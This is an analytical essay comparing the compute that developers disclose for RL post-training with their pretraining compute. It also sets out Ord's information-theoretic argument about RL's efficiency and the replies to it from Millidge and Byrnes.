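Developers of closed models publish neither their weights nor their full reasoning, but some disclose how much compute they used for training after pretraining. The figures range from under 2 per cent of pretraining compute, for RL on InstructGPT in 2022, to over 100 per cent, for the post-training of a coding model in 2026. They are not good evidence that today's reasoning RL moves models much further than chat RLHF did, because they mix different units and different kinds of training, and because most of the compute in RL goes into generating responses rather than changing weights.

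### What developers have disclosed

Few developers publish both the RL compute and the pretraining compute of a model. Ouyang and colleagues gave both for InstructGPT. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the GPU time for training R1-Zero and R1 from DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates the GPU time for pretraining DeepSeek-V3 itself. xAI made less precise statements in its product announcement *Grok 4* (2025), as did Cursor, which makes coding software, in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) and *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

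| Model | Training after the base model | Compared with | Share | Who gives the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B, 2022 | 60 petaflop/s-days on RL mixed with pretraining text | 3,640 petaflop/s-days, GPT-3's pretraining | 1.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | 101,000 H800-hours on RL | 2.66 million H800-hours, V3's pretraining | 3.8% | DeepSeek; Epoch AI for V3 |
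| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 41,000 H800-hours | 2.66 million H800-hours, V3's pretraining | 1.5% | DeepSeek; Epoch AI for V3 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | RL "at pretraining scale" | not stated | not stated | xAI |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | all post-training | pretraining of its base model | over 100% | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | "additional training and RL" | total compute, apparently including the base model's | 85% | Cursor |

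A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second for one day. An H800-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H800 chip, regardless of how much of the chip's capacity is used.

The InstructGPT figure of 60 petaflop/s-days probably overstates the compute used for RL, because it includes the pretraining text that Ouyang and colleagues mixed in, at eight examples for each of the 256,000 RL episodes. If every example filled the model's 2,048-token context, that text would total 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's pretraining. At the same compute per token, it would account for about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, leaving 9 for RL itself, or 0.25 per cent of pretraining. But the 60 excludes SFT, which took another 4.9, and the reward model. An outside analysis, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive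 retraining* (2023), puts the reward model at about 0.2 per cent of pretraining.

Although RLHF used only a small share of the training compute, Ouyang and colleagues judged that it did more to make the models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. R1's share looks smaller than R1-Zero's only because it excludes R1-Zero's run and the 5,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek used to create SFT data, both of which R1 depended on. Including both brings R1's total to about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5 per cent of V3's pretraining.

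The share also depends on how much compute went into the base model. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. An RL run that used as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's would be only 0.3 per cent of that.

xAI's statement is much harder to interpret. It ran RL for Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and "pretraining scale" could refer to the number of GPUs, the length of the run or the total computation. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI put the RL compute for Grok 4 at ten times that for Grok 3, which gives the growth but not the share. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours in total. Part of that estimate is an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up training since Grok 3, so it can't confirm what xAI claimed.

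Cursor reports that it scaled RL for Composer 1.5 by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model as its predecessor. It also reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model, but that comparison counts all post-training, not RL alone. The announcement doesn't name the base model or give the amount of compute for either stage.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If 85 per cent of the total compute came after that starting point, the later training used 5.7 times as much compute as training Kimi K2.5. But Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Composer 2, an earlier model built on the same base, went through continued pretraining on mostly code and then RL. If Composer 2.5 followed the same pattern and half the later compute went to RL, RL used 2.8 times as much compute as training Kimi K2.5.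 If a tenth went to RL, it used a little over half as much. Cursor also uses the behaviour of real users as a reward for its Composer models, so not all of this RL is reasoning RL.

### GPU time and arithmetic

A GPU-hour of RL usually involves less arithmetic than one of pretraining. In pretraining, the GPU processes all the tokens of a text at once. In RL, the model also has to write responses, which it does one token at a time. The GPU must read the model's weights from memory for each token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

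Lambert reported that generation took 5 to 14 times as much computation as the training updates in Olmo 3's RL. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so his figure probably reflects GPU time rather than the number of operations. At that ratio, the updates take 7 to 17 per cent of an RL run. For R1-Zero, that would be 0.25 to 0.6 per cent of V3's pretraining time.

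Converting GPU-hours to operations requires an assumption about what share of their peak speed the chips achieved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. For RL, their main text gives 5 to 20 per cent and their appendix 1 to 10 per cent. Using the geometric mean of each range, R1-Zero's 3.8 per cent of V3's GPU-hours converts to 1.7 per cent of V3's operations with the main text's RL range, or 0.5 per cent with the appendix's.

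InstructGPT's share, already measured in operations, was 1.6 per cent. So InstructGPT and R1-Zero, the best-known chat RLHF and RL-Zero runs, may have used about the same share of pretraining compute. Even if InstructGPT's pretraining text is left out, R1-Zero's share was only about two to seven times as large. If the announcements are right, the big increase came after R1-Zero.

### Final runs and research

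The final training run for a released model is also a small part of what a company spends on research compute. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. They put the share over roughly the following year at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers, though MiniMax's figure falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

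Suppose RL uses a fifth of the compute in a company's final training runs, and those runs use a tenth of its research compute. The final RL runs then use 2 per cent of research compute, but RL experiments could use half of the rest. DeepSeek, for instance, prepared for R1 by experimenting with a 30-billion-parameter model on other chips, and the GPU-hours in the table exclude that work.

Only the final training run affects how far a released model moves from its base model, because discarded experiments don't change the released weights. Total research spending is a better measure of how committed a company is to RL.

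### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that RL gives a model far less to learn from than pretraining does for the same compute. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he counts the information available to each in bits. One bit is what you learn from a fair coin toss.

In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but Ord estimates that a typical token supplies about 3 bits for most of the run, because a partly trained model can already guess much of the text.

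In RL with a pass/fail reward, the model writes an entire response, or episode, before it learns anything. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is never more than one bit, however many tokens the episode takes:

| Chance of success | Bits per episode | Bits per token, 10,000-token episode | Bits per token, million-token episode |
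|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.00008 | 0.0000008 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 0.00000008 |

Even at a 50 per cent success rate, pretraining supplies 30,000 times as many bits per token as RL with 10,000-token episodes. Ord considers a million tokens a reasonable guess for the episode length on software tasks that o3 could complete about half the time, which would raise the ratio to 3 million.

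By the same arithmetic, if each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps scored 512 responses, the correctness rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. V3's pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each is 5.5 terabytes. Pretraining therefore supplied about 8 million times as much information with 26 times as many GPU-hours, or roughly 300,000 times as much per GPU-hour.

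Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that neither method necessarily reaches its limit. Partial credit can raise the limit for RL, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. A bit about whether an attempt succeeded is also more valuable than one about the exact wording of a hasty web forum comment, because success always matters to the task.

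Ord's best guess is that the shortage makes the gains from RL narrower. RL made DeepMind's game-playing agents superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted. Ord therefore expects models trained with more RL to improve on the tasks their developers chose, with fewer unexpected gains elsewhere.

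### Why a few bits may be enough

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives the fullest reply in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Millidge starts by noting that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing.

He accepts Ord's count but argues that most of pretraining's bits are irrelevant to any given task, while the reward in RL measures only success at the task. If only one in 30,000 of pretraining's bits helps with competition mathematics, RL with 10,000-token episodes supplies as much useful information per token as pretraining does. No one has measured this fraction, so the argument shows only how RL could be efficient.

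Millidge agrees that RL can't teach a language from scratch. It works when the starting model needs only a few more bits of information to succeed, which is why developers now add "mid-training", further next-token training on text that resembles the target task. RL then moves the parameters a short distance in a very precise direction, though he notes that a small change to a large model's weights can change its outputs a lot.

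Shiromani's measurements fit this description, since reasoning RL moved the weights of the Olmo and Tülu models very little but affected their outputs far more than a random change would. A short run of SFT had a similarly large effect relative to how far it moved the weights, so this precision isn't unique to RL.

Another of Millidge's arguments is weaker. He observes that SFT on a model's own successful responses works less well than RL, even though SFT learns from every token, and concludes that the objective explains the gap. But a model learns nothing on average from imitating its own unselected text. The new information in its successful responses is that they succeeded, which is the same bit RL uses. The two methods can also perform more similarly than he suggests. In the chemistry experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, continual SFT on fresh correct answers (1–0 REINFORCE) matched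 GRPO's accuracy.

Developers' budgets for RL are a further reason to doubt that it is a poor use of compute, since a company that thought pretraining more valuable per GPU-hour could do more of that instead. This doesn't contradict Ord's count, because pretraining has steeply diminishing returns. If the loss that training can still remove is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, ten times the compute removes only 11 per cent of it. The last GPU-hour of each method could then be worth about the same, even if the model learned far more from the average hour of pretraining than from the average hour of RL.

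### How much ability comes from imitation

In July 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used Ord's argument to support the broader claim that language models still owe far more of their ability to imitation (his term for pretraining and SFT) than to reasoning RL. He doesn't deny that RL is useful, and expects companies to do more of it.

In one of his arguments, he compares how much each stage raises the chance of success. Suppose a model with random weights would complete a task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Imitation raises this to once in 1,000, and RL raises it to 90 per cent. Imitation then contributes log₂(10⁹⁷), or 322 bits, and RL about 10. The figures are made up, but they show how RL can turn a useless model into a useful one and still contribute a small part of the total bits. RL's part is not negligible when measured by KL divergence, because a rise from 0.1 to 90 per cent requires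 a KL(trained‖base) of at least 5.9 nats per response.

Byrnes also points to evidence from models' behaviour. Base models can often match RL-trained ones when they get many attempts or a better sampling method. Reasoning text is still mostly readable, although rewarding only the answer does nothing to keep it readable. AI companies also still pay for expert text for their models to imitate. He cautions that much of the research on base models used older, open models with less RL than today's leading ones.

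Byrnes's estimate of the weight change is less convincing. He reasons that if RL takes half the compute, it might supply 0.01 per cent of the information and, unless the learning rates are very different, 0.01 per cent of the weight change. But with the Adam optimiser, the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate, even when the gradient is mostly noise. In Olmo-3-7B, RL-Zero moved the weights 0.2 to 0.4 per cent as far as a late stretch of pretraining did. That is well above 0.01 per cent, though still tiny, which favours his argument.

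Commenters on his essay objected that some bits matter more than others. It takes bits to encode which pastry a bakery is famous for, and it also takes bits to encode a goal that affects everything the model does, so a small amount of information from RL could matter a great deal for safety. Byrnes replied that pretraining shapes goals too. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has already learned something like goal-seeking from human text.

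Readable reasoning is also limited evidence that RL has left a model close to its base, because a model might express a new idea in familiar words, as a mathematician can. Byrnes accepts this and claims only that RL can't have completely transformed a model whose reasoning still reads like ordinary text. Even that is uncertain for a model such as R1, whose developers trained it to write readably.

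The bit count depends on the length of the task. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each right 10 per cent of the time. Its chance of success is 10⁻²⁰. If RL raises each step to 95 per cent, the chance becomes 36 per cent, a gain of 65 bits, although RL has taught no new kind of step. Byrnes answers that a random model's chance also falls on longer tasks, so imitation's contribution grows as well. Imitation's contribution therefore stays larger, but the ratio between the two varies with task length.

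Credit for a model's final ability is hard to divide between pretraining and RL. Rush reports that lowering the pretraining loss of Composer 2 improved its performance after RL. If better pretraining makes RL more effective, part of the final ability comes from the combination rather than from either stage alone. Distillation is also hard to classify. When one company trains a model on the reasoning of another company's RL-trained model, the method is imitation, but Byrnes counts the result as RL.

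### Whether a larger share means a larger movement

Within a single recipe, more RL generally moves a model further. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If every step uses the same compute, doubling the compute roughly quadruples the KL. In OLMo 2 1B's reasoning run, leverage stayed roughly constant, so KL grew roughly with the square of the distance the weights moved.

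In reasoning RL, each step takes more compute as responses lengthen. If response length grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute yields only ten times as many updates. When every response in a group earns the same reward, the group also adds to RL's share of compute without changing the weights.

The KL penalty can change how far RL moves a model even when the amount of training is the same. In the Reddit summarisation runs, halving the penalty coefficient multiplied the KL by five, although the coefficient has almost no effect on compute.

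Compute is an even worse guide to how far a model moves when comparing different kinds of training. InstructGPT's SFT took about a twelfth as much compute as its RL stage, yet in later pipelines SFT moved the weights much further than RL did. DPO uses little compute because it skips sampling, but in OLMo 2 1B it changed the outputs more than the reasoning RL that followed did.

Ord's ceiling also does not limit how far a model can move. The reward for a 10,000-token response carries at most one bit, but it raises or lowers the probability of all 10,000 tokens. A model could therefore move far from its base while learning little about the task, as when unrewarded reasoning text drifts.

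The rise in RL's share of training compute from InstructGPT's 1.6 per cent to Cursor's 85 per cent gives developers much more opportunity to move a model with RL. Whether they do depends on the learning rate, the penalty and how often the model's attempts at a problem differ in reward. None of the compute figures in the table is accompanied by a measurement of KL divergence from the base model. Composer 2.5's base model, Kimi K2.5, is public, but Cursor hasn't released Composer 2.5's weights, so outsiders can't compare the two sets of weights to see what the extra compute changed.
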